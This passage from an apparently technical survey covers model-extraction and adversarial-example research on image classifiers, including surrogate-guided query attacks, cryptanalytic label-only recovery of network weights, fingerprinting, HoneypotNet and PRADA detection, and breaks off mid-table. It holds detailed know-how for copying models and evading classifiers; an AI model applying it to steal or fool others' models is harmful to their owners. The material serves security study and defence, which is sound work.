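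An attacker can also combine the two approaches, using a copy or any other surrogate as a guide. Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2019 biasing the random directions of a score-based attack towards the surrogate's gradient. Even a poor surrogate helps, because each random direction captures so little of the true gradient. On Inception v3, a surrogate gradient whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.1 captures as much of it as 2,682 random directions do on average. Testing those directions with two queries each would take more than 5,000 queries per step, whereas the attacker can measure the score's slope along the surrogate's gradient with two.

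Suya and colleagues described another combination in 2020. Their attacker first submits an adversarial example made on local models and, if it does not transfer, uses it as the starting point of a query attack. The attacker also retrains the local models on the target's answers. In the two-pixel case, an attack on the surrogate 5a − 2.5 moves (0.7, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.6), which the target still labels positive. But the new point is 0.08 from the target's boundary, while the original was 0.2 away. Moving from the new point to the boundary brings the total change to 0.26, somewhat more than the shortest possible change of 0.2.

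A copy with a low transfer rate is more useful if its failed examples also reduce the number of queries a direct attack needs. Suppose building the copy takes 6,400 queries, its examples transfer only 10 per cent of the time, and a direct attack takes 1,000 queries per image. Used only for transfer, the copy breaks even after 64 images. If failed examples also halved the queries needed for the direct attack, it would break even after 6,400/(1,000 − 0.9 × 500), or about 12 images. The saving from failed examples is hypothetical and would have to be measured for each target. The surrogate-guided version of Xu and colleagues' label-only attack uses the same principle with labels instead of scores.

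### Whether robust models are easier to copy

Training a model to resist adversarial examples may make it easier to copy. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) used Knockoff Nets to copy ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers of house numbers, querying them with ImageNet pictures. The table shows how often the copies agreed with their targets.

| Target | Clean accuracy of target | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
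|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.14% | 57.50% | 72.01% | 84.84% |
| With PGD examples, budget 0.05 | 96.40% | 63.37% | 75.59% | 87.37% |
| With PGD examples, budget 0.10 | 96.47% | 65.83% | 76.76% | 86.28% |
| With PGD examples, budget 0.15 | 96.42% | 63.34% | 75.29% | 85.54% |

The difference reaches 8 points with few queries and is at most 2.5 points with 50,000. Across all datasets, Khaled and colleagues report up to 1.2 times the agreement with less than three quarters of the queries. Two rows of their results, for targets trained with FGSM and with PGD at a budget of 0.03, contain identical figures at 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which suggests a copying error.

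The larger problem is that the paper's adversarial training differs from the standard method. It generates adversarial examples once, adds them to the training set and retrains the network, whereas the standard method keeps generating new examples against the network as it changes. Standard adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but here it rose slightly. The results may therefore apply to models trained on more varied data rather than to robust ones.

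Khaled and colleagues also report that copies of the adversarially trained models were about as robust as their targets. Their explanation is that examples made to fool the target fool the copy less often. They did not measure how often examples made to fool the copy also fool the target, which is the kind of transfer an attacker needs.

Papernot and colleagues tested the substitute attack against adversarially trained models. When they periodically added batches of adversarial examples to the Google model's training data, much as Khaled and colleagues did, the attack still fooled the model on every test digit. They then trained their own network with fresh FGSM examples after every batch and compared the substitute attack with FGSM computed directly on that network.

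| Budget in training | Budget of attack | FGSM on the target itself | FGSM on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training with a budget of 0.15, the target was easier to fool with attacks computed on a substitute model than with attacks computed on its own weights. This is a sign of gradient masking, because the substitute learned the target's labels but not its flattened gradients. The substitute attack defeated defensive distillation for the same reason. Training with a budget of 0.3 stopped the attack almost completely at that budget, even though it fooled the substitute on 93.55 per cent of images.

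According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers have used this attack to show that their defences are robust against an attacker who lacks access to the weights. The last row of the table shows why a low success rate is weak evidence. At a budget of 0.4, the substitute attack fooled the target on about 10 per cent of images, while a single gradient step on the target itself fooled it on nearly 30 per cent.

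## Using boundary points to copy a model

A label-only attack finds points on the target's decision boundary, and an attacker can use the same points to copy the model. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied the simplest case, linear spam filters that return only a label. They recovered the weights with a series of binary searches, each along a single feature.

### Recovering a linear classifier from labels

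Suppose a binary search on the two-pixel classifier has found the boundary point (0.367, 0.6). The attacker lowers a by 0.1, which makes the image negative, and then measures how far each pixel alone has to rise before the label turns positive again. The answer is 0.1 for pixel a and 0.075 for pixel b. A pixel with more weight needs a smaller change, so the weights are in the ratio 1/0.1 to 1/0.075, or 3 to 4. The constant follows from the boundary point, since 3 × 0.367 + 4 × 0.6 ≈ 3.5.

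With only two pixels, any two boundary points, such as (0.367, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.35), fix the ratio of the weights and bias at 3 : 4 : −3.5. The scale remains unknown, so a copy with the score 6a + 8b − 7 would label every image correctly but give (0.7, 0.6) a 0.88 probability of being positive instead of 0.73.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) report in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that the number of queries needed to copy a linear model grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. Each query in a binary search halves the error in one weight. At 20 halvings per weight, copying a linear classifier of 784-pixel digits takes about 15,700 labels, while equation solving takes 785 scores.

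### Evading a linear classifier with fewer queries

Lowd and Meek's spammer, however, only needed a message that passes the filter with close to the lowest total penalty, where each change to the text adds a penalty. For filters that record only whether each word is present, Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer can find a message with at most twice the minimum penalty without first measuring all the weights.

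An L-infinity attack on the linear digit classifier takes about 824 queries, roughly a nineteenth of the number needed to copy the weights. The best attack changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down depending only on the sign of its weight. At a boundary point, the attacker can find each sign with one query, because the sign determines which label the classifier returns after a small increase in that pixel. The remaining queries are for two binary searches, one to find the boundary point and another to set the size of the change.

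The advantage depends on which norm the attacker minimises. The closest boundary point to (0.7, 0.6) in L2 is (0.58, 0.44). The change of (−0.12, −0.16) has the same 3:4 ratio as the weights, so the attacker can recover the whole classifier, up to scale, from this one point. In L1, which adds up the absolute changes, the closest point is (0.7, 0.35), which shows only that b has the larger weight. In L-infinity, both pixels fall by 0.143, which shows only that both weights are positive.

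Otto and colleagues prove this in general for linear models. A single closest boundary point is enough to copy the model if the distance is differentiable, as L2 is. With L1 or L-infinity, p + 1 points are enough for a model with p inputs. They study services that give out such points as explanations, for example by telling a rejected loan applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. If a service instead returns the nearest point whose whole neighbourhood has the other label, the attacker needs at most one additional label query for each explanation. An exact L2 attack on a linear classifier therefore also produces a complete copy, so evasion takes fewer queries than copying only if the attacker accepts a change larger than the minimum or uses another norm.

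### Choosing training images near the boundary

Attackers of deep networks usually train a copy on the target's answers, and boundary points can help them choose which images to submit. Choosing images this way is a form of active learning, in which the learner picks the examples to be labelled instead of taking a random sample. According to Otto and colleagues, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) and Pal and colleagues (2020) framed model extraction as active learning to reduce the number of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared extraction to a kind of active learning in which the learner may invent its own inputs, as an attacker querying a prediction service can.

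ActiveThief, the attack by Pal and colleagues, starts with a large pool of unlabelled public images. The attacker submits a few to the target model, trains a copy on the answers, uses the copy to choose the next batch, and repeats. The attacker can choose images by running DeepFool on the copy and picking those that need the smallest change to switch class, which are the ones closest to the copy's boundary. These images are then submitted unaltered. The attacker can also pick the images on which the copy is least certain, or those that differ most from the images already submitted. A combined strategy uses DeepFool to shortlist images and then selects a varied subset.

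In *CloudLeak* (Yu and colleagues, 2020), the attacker makes adversarial examples on a network that already performs a similar task, sends them to the target, and trains the network further on the target's answers. Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack also submits altered images, but its steps often lead away from the boundary. Unlike ActiveThief, which can only choose images from its pool, CloudLeak can create images near a boundary. In both ActiveThief and CloudLeak, however, the attacker computes the boundary on a model other than the target.

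Suppose the current copy of the two-pixel classifier has the score 5a − 2.5 and the pool contains the images (0.55, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). The first is 0.05 from the copy's boundary and the second is 0.4 away, so the DeepFool strategy submits the first. The target labels it positive, as the copy already did. The second image would have been more useful, because the copy labels it positive and the target labels it negative.

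### Whether boundary queries are the most informative

When a linear classifier returns only labels, queries near its boundary are much more informative than random ones. Along a line of length 1, a thousand random queries typically locate the crossing point to within about 0.002, while a binary search reaches the same precision in nine queries. Otto and colleagues also work out which labels an attacker can predict without sending a query. If (0, 0.6) is negative and (0.7, 0.6) is positive, then (0.9, 0.6) must be positive too, since a straight line crosses a flat boundary only once.

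Random queries become less useful as the copy improves. The copy 3a + 4b − 5 disagrees with the target on a third of all two-pixel images, so one random query in three reveals an error. The better copy 3a + 4b − 3.6 disagrees on only one image in 40. The images on which a copy and the target disagree lie between their boundaries, so when the copy is good, an attacker can find them by searching near the copy's boundary. Early in the attack, that boundary can be far from the target's, and a varied or random sample may work just as well.

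Boundary queries can also be too similar to one another. If an attacker knows each boundary point to within 0.0007, two points 0.42 apart give the direction of the line to within about 0.2 degrees, but with two points 0.01 apart the error can reach 8 degrees. This is why it helps to choose queries that are both close to the boundary and varied, as ActiveThief does.

If the target returns scores, the location of a query matters much less, because equation solving works just as well with images far from the boundary. The exception is a saturated classifier, whose probabilities round to 0 or 1 for most images, so queries near the boundary provide more information.

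Papers on extraction often assume that boundary queries are valuable. Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) state in *CITED* that extraction typically involves informative samples near the decision boundary, and they base a defence for graph neural networks on this claim. One of the three works they cite for the claim is the Boundary Attack, which fools a classifier without copying it. They also say that attackers tend to use natural inputs, and cite Knockoff Nets, whose basic version picks public images at random.

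Results on image classifiers suggest that other choices can matter at least as much as querying near the boundary. Zhao and colleagues always queried the images on which their copy was least certain, but its fidelity varied widely with how they had trained it beforehand. Jagielski and colleagues made a faithful copy with only 250 queries and without looking for the boundary, because they had the target's training images and also trained on guessed labels. Reversing the step direction improved Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow's substitute attack, which fits the idea that queries near the boundary help, but less clipping may also explain the improvement.

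Finding a precise boundary point also takes many queries. If each point takes 26 halvings, at one query per halving, 50,000 queries yield about 1,900 points. The same number of queries would label 50,000 natural images. An attacker who only wants a good training set has little reason to locate the boundary so precisely, but recovering the model's weights requires that precision.

### How a bend reveals a neuron

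Cryptanalytic extraction aims to recover a network's parameters, up to changes that leave its outputs the same. The name comes from code-breaking. A ReLU network and a block cipher both alternate secret linear steps with simple nonlinear ones, and the attacker of either chooses inputs to uncover the secret numbers.

The attack works because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the score is a linear function of the pixels. Suppose the two-pixel classifier has an extra hidden neuron that outputs max(0, a − b), and the classifier adds twice that output to the score. When b is larger than a, the neuron is off and the score is still 3a + 4b − 3.5. When a is larger, the neuron is on and the score is 5a + 2b − 3.5.

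An attacker who sees scores can detect the neuron's switch anywhere along the line a = b. At (0.2, 0.2), for instance, the slope for a rises from 3 to 5 and the slope for b falls from 4 to 2. These changes, 2 and −2, are proportional to the neuron's weights, 1 and −1.

With label-only access, an attacker cannot see the same switch, because every image near (0.2, 0.2) is labelled negative. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, realised that the attacker can look for it on the decision boundary. In the example, the boundary follows 3a + 4b = 3.5 as far as (0.5, 0.5), then follows 5a + 2b = 3.5. An attacker who starts on the boundary at (0.367, 0.6) and continues in a straight line along it reaches (0.6, 0.425), which is no longer on the boundary. The boundary must therefore bend between these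 points, and a further search locates the bend.

Labels give the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend, but not the size of the slopes, so the attacker can't just subtract one slope from the other. A second bend caused by the same neuron solves this problem. If the boundary with a third class bends at (0.8, 0.8), the two bends determine the line a = b and therefore the ratio of the weights, 1 : −1. In a network with 3,072 inputs, each bend is a flat surface of 3,070 dimensions, and two of them normally determine a first-layer neuron.

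The full attack repeats these steps for each layer:

1. Find many bends, and measure the normal of the boundary on both sides of each.
2. Work out which bends belong to the same neuron by checking whether they fit on one flat surface.
3. Calculate the neuron's weights from these bends, up to an unknown factor.
4. Determine the sign of that factor, which decides on which side the neuron is on. The bends alone do not distinguish max(0, a − b) from max(0, b − a).
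5. Use the recovered layer to compute the inputs to the next one, where that layer's switching surfaces are flat again.

### From logits to labels

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov began this line of research in 2020 by treating model extraction as a cryptanalytic problem. Their method applied to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, but it had to try nearly all combinations of signs. The largest network they extracted had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size, and used their method on a network with eight hidden layers.

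According to Carlini and colleagues, these attacks depend on logits with 64-bit precision, which the attacker needs to measure slopes. Few services return logits that precise. Chen, Dong and colleagues then attacked networks that return only labels, but their search for the signs took exponential time, and they stopped at four hidden neurons. The same search would have taken about 2²⁵⁶ steps on the network that Carlini and colleagues attacked next.

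Carlini and colleagues report using output labels to extract, in polynomial time, all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons. To find a neuron's sign, they start at a bend it causes in the decision boundary and walk along the boundary in both directions. Movement on the side where the neuron is on affects later layers, so that walk should reach a bend caused by a neuron in a later layer sooner. One pair of walks can give the wrong answer, so they take a vote over 100 to 1,000 bends per neuron.

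The walks relied on white-box access, which weakens the result. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) points out that for trained networks, Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's direction from the weights and read the switches from the network's internal states. An attacker with only labels would have to estimate both. A small error in the direction can look like a bend, and a step that is too long can skip a real bend.

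Carlini and colleagues later added a demonstration that used only labels, but on an artificial, untrained network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its weight vectors were at right angles to one another, and each neuron was active for about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues explain that these choices make the signs much easier to find.

### Neurons that never switch

The claim of polynomial time also depends on finding bends for every neuron. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, presented at the Crypto conference in August 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue that this becomes unrealistic in deep networks. A neuron with the output max(0, a + b + 1) is on for every two-pixel image, so it never causes a bend. The attacker still needs its weights to continue, because it passes information to the next layer. A neuron that is always off contributes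 nothing, so the attacker can ignore it.

To see how common such neurons are, they trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and fed them random noise. In each layer, they looked for the neuron least likely to switch off and the one least likely to switch on. The probabilities of these rare switches fell exponentially with depth. The number of bends found for a neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is on. A neuron that is off for one input in a million therefore yields about 250,000 times fewer bends than one that is on half the time.

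Missing even one of these neurons damages the rest of the copy. Ito and colleagues left out a single always-on neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more bends reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off above zero. It was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the target's width.

Their remedy uses bends from the following layer. An always-on neuron acts as a linear function, so its effect is part of the weights the attacker can measure one layer later. If a layer has several such neurons, the attacker recovers only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the outputs. In tests on layers with 1, 2 and 13 always-on neurons, the method found the right number of these neurons and recovered the combinations almost exactly.

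The copy gives the same answers as the target as long as the neurons classed as always on or always off stay that way, but it is not functionally equivalent. If there are k such neurons and each changes state with probability at most ε, the copy agrees with the target on at least a fraction 1 − kε of inputs. This probability is measured over the random noise in the attacker's queries, and other inputs could switch some of these neurons more often. Polynomial complexity therefore remains plausible for a copy with very high fidelity on a stated distribution, but not for an exact one.

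### Extraction from labels alone

In their 2026 paper, Ito and colleagues replaced the walks with a calculation on data the attacker already has. When a neuron is on, its weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary, so the boundary's normal should line up more strongly with those weights where the neuron is on than where it is off. In the example with the extra neuron, the normal is (3, 4) where a is smaller than b and (5, 2) where a is larger. The cosines of these normals with the neuron's weights (1, −1) are −0.14 and 0.39. The second is larger in absolute value, so the neuron is on where a is larger than b.

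For neurons in deeper layers, the earlier layers distort these angles, so Ito and colleagues correct for the distortion before comparing them. They tested their method against the boundary walks on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, giving both methods exact data from the earlier steps. With 50 bends per neuron, the new method found 506 of 510 signs, while the boundary walks found 337.

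They then ran a complete attack, using only labels, on four smaller networks with hidden layers of 16 neurons. Bends from different neurons sometimes appeared to come from the same neuron, so they tested each candidate by predicting where else the boundary should bend and checking whether it did.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
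| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active for at most 1 per cent of random inputs. Agreement on random noise is a demanding test in one respect, because networks trained separately on the same data agree much less on noise than on test images. But the attacker also started the search for bends from random inputs, and the paper gives no agreement figures for real images of digits or clothing.

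At Clarifai's old price, 106 billion queries would cost about $250 million. Nearly all of them are used to find bends, at about 265,000 queries per bend, because measuring the boundary's direction on each side takes 784 line searches. With the same number of queries, HopSkipJump could attack more than 5 million images at 20,000 queries each. Evasion therefore takes far fewer queries than copying here, consistent with Lowd and Meek's observation.

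The attack could still be made to work with far fewer labels. A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information. The six-layer network has about 14,100 parameters, and the recovered weight vectors were accurate to about 17 bits. In principle, about 72,000 labels could carry that much information, less than a millionth of the number used. Ito and colleagues say that collecting bends is the step that most needs improvement.

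The table compares the largest networks in these studies.

| Attack | Access | Hidden layers | Parameters | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | logits | 1 of 128 | about 100,000 | exponential search for signs |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024 | logits | 8 of 256 | about 1.25 million | new method covers only the signs |
| Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024 | labels | 2 of 2 | – | exponential search for signs |
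| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | labels | 3 of 256, 1 of 64 | 935,370 | white-box help with signs |
| Carlini and colleagues, later update | labels | 3 of 32 | about 3,500 | artificial, untrained network |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | labels | 6 of 16 | about 14,100 | 106 billion queries |

The largest trained network in the table that was recovered from labels without white-box help is about 66 times smaller than the CIFAR-10 network in the headline result. Bartoldson and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 robustness record with a WideResNet of about 366 million parameters, roughly 26,000 times as many as that recovered network has.

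### Precision and valid images

The label-only attacks assume that the target calculates with high precision and accepts any real numbers as input. An ordinary image file allows only 256 levels per colour value, so a binary search along one pixel ends after eight halvings. The random inputs used to find bends include negative values and values above 1, which such a file cannot store. A service that accepts only standard image files would block these attacks in their present form, but it would not block an attacker who trains a copy on its answers.

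Precision is also a problem inside the attack. Small errors in the first layer carry over to the second and grow from there. Ito and colleagues (2025) describe both their own method and the original label-only attack as entirely theoretical, because the analysis assumes bends without numerical noise. The complete attacks of 2026 work despite the noise in networks of up to six narrow hidden layers. It is not yet known whether they extend to deeper and wider networks.

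### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at many positions. An attacker can treat each position as a separate neuron whose weights are zero outside a small patch, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues thought the existing method would work unchanged. But many networks also use max pooling, which passes on only the largest response in a small window. The pooling creates extra bends where two responses tie for the largest, and the weights calculated from such a bend are the difference between two copies of the filter.

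*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, posted in August 2026, adapts label-only extraction to max pooling and replaces the slow calculation that groups bends by neuron. The new calculation was several orders of magnitude faster in tests on fully connected networks and a version of LeNet-5, but the attacker still has to find the bends.

All these attacks on convolutional networks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attacker can work it out from the recovered weights. With a 5 × 5 filter on a 28 × 28 image, a recovered neuron has at most 25 nonzero weights out of 784, and their arrangement gives the size of the filter. The distance between neighbouring patches of nonzero weights gives the stride. Neurons that share a filter have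 the same weights in different places, so the number of distinct sets of weights gives the number of filters. Differences between two shifted copies of a filter indicate max pooling and the size of the pooling window.

Liu and colleagues report recovering the architecture of every network they tested, using either logits or labels, with only a few additional queries. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) also removes the need to know the architecture in advance. Liu and colleagues' method starts from weights that another attack has recovered, so an attacker with only labels still has to find enough bends first.

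## Adversarial examples as evidence of copying

A model's owner can also use boundary points and adversarial examples to test whether another model is a copy. A copy that inherits the target's decision boundary should repeat some of its peculiar mistakes, while an independently trained model should make different ones. The owner can keep a secret set of these inputs, called a fingerprint, and submit them to a suspect's prediction service.

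### The matching test

The owner submits n fingerprint inputs to the suspect and counts the number m that get the same label from the suspect as from the target. If the matching rate, m/n, reaches a chosen threshold, the owner treats the suspect as a probable copy. Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate, which is the share of real copies that reach it, and the false-accusation rate, which is the share of independent models that reach it.

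Researchers often compare fingerprints by their AUC, which doesn't require fixing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy matches the fingerprint better than a randomly chosen independent model does. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### IPGuard and points near the boundary

Ordinary test images make a poor fingerprint, because good classifiers agree on most of them. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, use points just past the decision boundary instead. They pick two classes, i and j, start from an image that the target labels i, and minimise

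max(0, Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + max(0, highest remaining logit − Zᵢ(x))

where Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The first term reaches zero once class j leads class i by k. The second keeps every other class below these two. A small k therefore gives a point close to the boundary between i and j.

For the two-pixel classifier with k = 0.1, one such point is (0.57, 0.42), which scores −0.11. A slightly modified copy with the score 3.1a + 3.9b − 3.5 also labels it negative, but the independent model 5a − 2.5 labels it positive. The point (0.58, 0.44), exactly on the target's boundary, would be less reliable because the target labels it negative, while the modified copy gives it a score of 0.014 and labels it positive. A point far from the boundary, such as (0.1, 0.1), is negative for all three models and so can't distinguish them.

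Cao and colleagues tested fingerprints of 100 points. On CIFAR-10, they used 15 modified versions of the target and 80 independent models. They had made the modified versions by fine-tuning, partly retraining or compressing the target. These versions matched the target on at least 71 per cent of the points and the independent models on at most 9 per cent, so any threshold in between would have identified every copy without flagging any independent model. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 90 and 1 per cent, with ten models in each group.

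All of these copies started from the target's weights. Copies trained on the target's outputs are harder to recognise because their training starts from scratch, and Cao and colleagues did not test them. Two later studies did, and IPGuard performed much worse, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10. In the first study, copies gave the fingerprint label on 17.61 per cent of points, and independent models did so on 16.29 per cent.

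### How ordinary transfer leads to false accusations

Because adversarial examples often transfer between unrelated models, an owner who uses them as a fingerprint may accuse an innocent developer.

The target labels the two-pixel adversarial example (0.55, 0.45) negative, while the independent model 5a − 2.5 labels it positive, so the example distinguishes the two. With a larger perturbation budget, FGSM produces (0.4, 0.3), which both models label negative. A copy could undergo more changes and still label this second example negative, but that label no longer distinguishes a copy from an independent model.

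Cao and colleagues found the same problem when they used FGSM examples as fingerprints on CIFAR-10. One independent VGG-16 network matched the original model on 78 per cent of them, while one modified copy matched on only 74 per cent, so any threshold low enough to flag that copy would also have flagged the independent network. Examples made with the iterated sign method transferred less. Independent models matched on at most 3 per cent of them, but the most heavily compressed copy matched on only 9 per cent.

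### Conferrable adversarial examples

Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, search directly for examples that transfer to copies but not to independent models. They score an altered image x with target label t as

conferrability = T(copies) · [1 − T(independent models)]

where T is the share of models in the group that give x the label t. For a copy of the two-pixel classifier and the independent model 5a − 2.5, the image (0.55, 0.45) has a score of 1 · (1 − 0) = 1. The image (0.4, 0.3) has a score of 1 · (1 − 1) = 0.

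An owner can't compute these shares for models that other people hold, so Lukas and colleagues used stand-ins, training 18 copies on the target's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels. They then adjusted each image to raise its conferrability across all 36 models and kept only images that scored at least 0.95.

The scores were much lower on networks not used in the search. The table shows how often new CIFAR-10 networks gave the fingerprint label, and the threshold Lukas and colleagues chose for each L-infinity budget.

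| Budget | Copies, average | Independent models, average | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 63% |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 87% |

A larger budget makes copies match more reliably, but it raises the independent models' matching rate even more. Random guessing would match 10 per cent of the time, and Lukas and colleagues attribute part of the independent models' excess over that rate to similar classes. If the target mislabels an altered cat as a dog, an independent network is also more likely to choose "dog" than "ship". Independent models trained on a different dataset matched less often, so a competitor who trained honestly on the same public images as the owner runs the greatest risk of a false accusation.

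Even so, the fingerprint separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.0) in a test on ten unseen copies and independent models. IPGuard reached 0.63 in the same study. The fingerprint also survived copying with Knockoff Nets, with Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack and with the method of Jagielski and colleagues. It did not survive when the copy went through adversarial training from the start, because such training removes the inherited weaknesses that make up the fingerprint. These copies matched on 15 per cent of the inputs at a budget of 0.025, below the threshold of 75 per cent.

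### Fingerprints from universal perturbations

An adversarial example tests the boundary near one image. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, test many parts of the boundary at once with a universal perturbation, a single change v that fools the target on most images. They reason that universal perturbations lie mostly in a small set of directions, and that a copy's directions match the target's more closely than an independent model's do.

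The owner computes v on the target and sorts the training images into 100 clusters by the target's internal features. The owner then takes one image from each cluster and queries the suspect with and without v:

fingerprint = [f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(x₁₀₀), f(x₁₀₀ + v)]

If the suspect is a copy, adding v should change its answers much as it changes the target's. Peng and colleagues train a small network, the encoder, to convert each fingerprint into a vector, rather than counting matching labels. The encoder learns from five copies and five independent models to place the copies' vectors near the target's and the independent models' vectors far away. The similarity score is the cosine between the suspect's vector and the target's.

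On CIFAR-10, copies averaged about 0.99 and independent models between 0.05 and 0.30, depending on their architecture. The gap was smaller on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where copies averaged 0.73 to 0.82 and independent models 0.24 to 0.29.

| Data | Universal perturbations, AUC | IPGuard, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.98 | 0.61 |

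Peng and colleagues also report that 20 fingerprints are enough to detect a copy with more than 99.99 per cent confidence. Each fingerprint contains 200 queries, so this takes 4,000 queries to the suspect model. The confidence comes from a t-test of whether the suspect's average similarity is higher than that of known independent models. The difference was statistically significant for every copy.

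But a suspect can be more similar to the original than the average independent model is without being a copy. On CIFAR-10, independent GoogLeNet networks had an average similarity score of 0.30, and independent ResNets 0.05. With enough fingerprints, even a slight excess over the average would be significant in a t-test, so collecting more fingerprints from one suspect could make a false accusation more likely. A safer test would compare the suspect's score with the full range of scores from many independent models.

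### How many innocent models a test would accuse

None of these experiments is large enough to establish a very low false-accusation rate. If a test flags none of 80 randomly chosen independent models, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With ten models, it could be as high as 26 per cent. Many of the models in these studies also share an architecture and training set, so they poorly reflect the variety among real competitors' models.

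Even a low rate of false accusations matters if the owner tests many suspects. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 services are copies, and that a test catches all five but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent services. It would flag about 10 innocent services, so about two out of three accusations would be wrong. Cao and colleagues recommend using a match as a reason to collect other evidence before going to court.

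### HoneypotNet

Fingerprints rely on weaknesses that the target happens to have. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, instead alter the target's answers so that anyone who trains on them gets a copy with a known weakness. The owner replaces the classifier's last layer with a "honeypot" layer and repeats three steps 30 times:

1. Train a small stand-in copy on the honeypot layer's answers to public images.
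2. Compute a universal perturbation that makes the stand-in choose a preset class. The perturbation fills only a small square, so it works like an adversarial patch.
3. Adjust the honeypot layer H to minimise L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), t), where F is the original classifier, δ is the patch and t is the preset class.

The first term keeps the answers to ordinary images close to the original ones, and the second associates the patch with class t. The copier never sees the patch, but the altered probabilities for ordinary images carry enough information about it for the copy to inherit the weakness. To test a suspect, the owner adds the patch to images of other classes and checks whether the suspect assigns more than 10 per cent of them to class t.

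Wang and colleagues tried five copying methods with 30,000 queries each. The table gives the results for Knockoff Nets, where "patch success" is the share of patched images that the copy assigns to class t.

| Data | Copy's accuracy, unprotected target | Copy's accuracy, HoneypotNet | Patch success, unprotected target | Patch success, HoneypotNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.96% | 82.28% | 12.47% | 59.35% |
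| CIFAR-100 | 52.66% | 50.59% | 0.90% | 85.71% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 61.25% | 60.04% | 0.14% | 78.31% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 73.25% | 69.03% | 0.47% | 79.13% |

Across all five methods and four datasets, patch success ranged from 56.99 to 92.35 per cent. In the ownership test, every copy of a protected model exceeded the 10 per cent threshold by a wide margin, and no copy of an unprotected model exceeded 2 per cent. Universal patches, like other adversarial examples, can transfer to unrelated networks, but Wang and colleagues did not test independently trained models, so the false-accusation rate is unknown.

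The method also worked against a copier who used only labels, with patch success of at least 78.59 per cent. This is surprising, because the honeypot layer should leave the top label of most ordinary images unchanged. *D-ADD* notes that defences which only adjust the probabilities usually offer almost no protection against such a copier.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes planted weaknesses as a way to make later extraction less effective, but HoneypotNet lowered the copies' accuracy by only 1.9 points on average. How much the defense harms the owner's model is less clear. The HoneypotNet paper says that the protected model keeps its performance, but it plots that model's accuracy only for CIFAR-10 and otherwise relies on the accuracy of the copies. The second term of the objective also trains the owner's service to respond to the patch, so anyone who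 discovers the patch could fool the service as well as the copy.

### Detecting suspicious queries with PRADA

A service can also look for copying as it happens. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) compares each new image from a client with that client's earlier images of the same predicted class and records the distance to the nearest one. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary images, but artificial queries often produce spikes. In Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack, for example, each step changes every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, so before clipping, each new image is at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the one it came from.

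After 100 queries, PRADA calculates the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 when values follow a bell curve. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold. The table shows how many queries four attacks made before an alarm. Juuti and colleagues designed the last two.

| Target and threshold | False alarms | Tramèr and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues | T-RND | COLOR |
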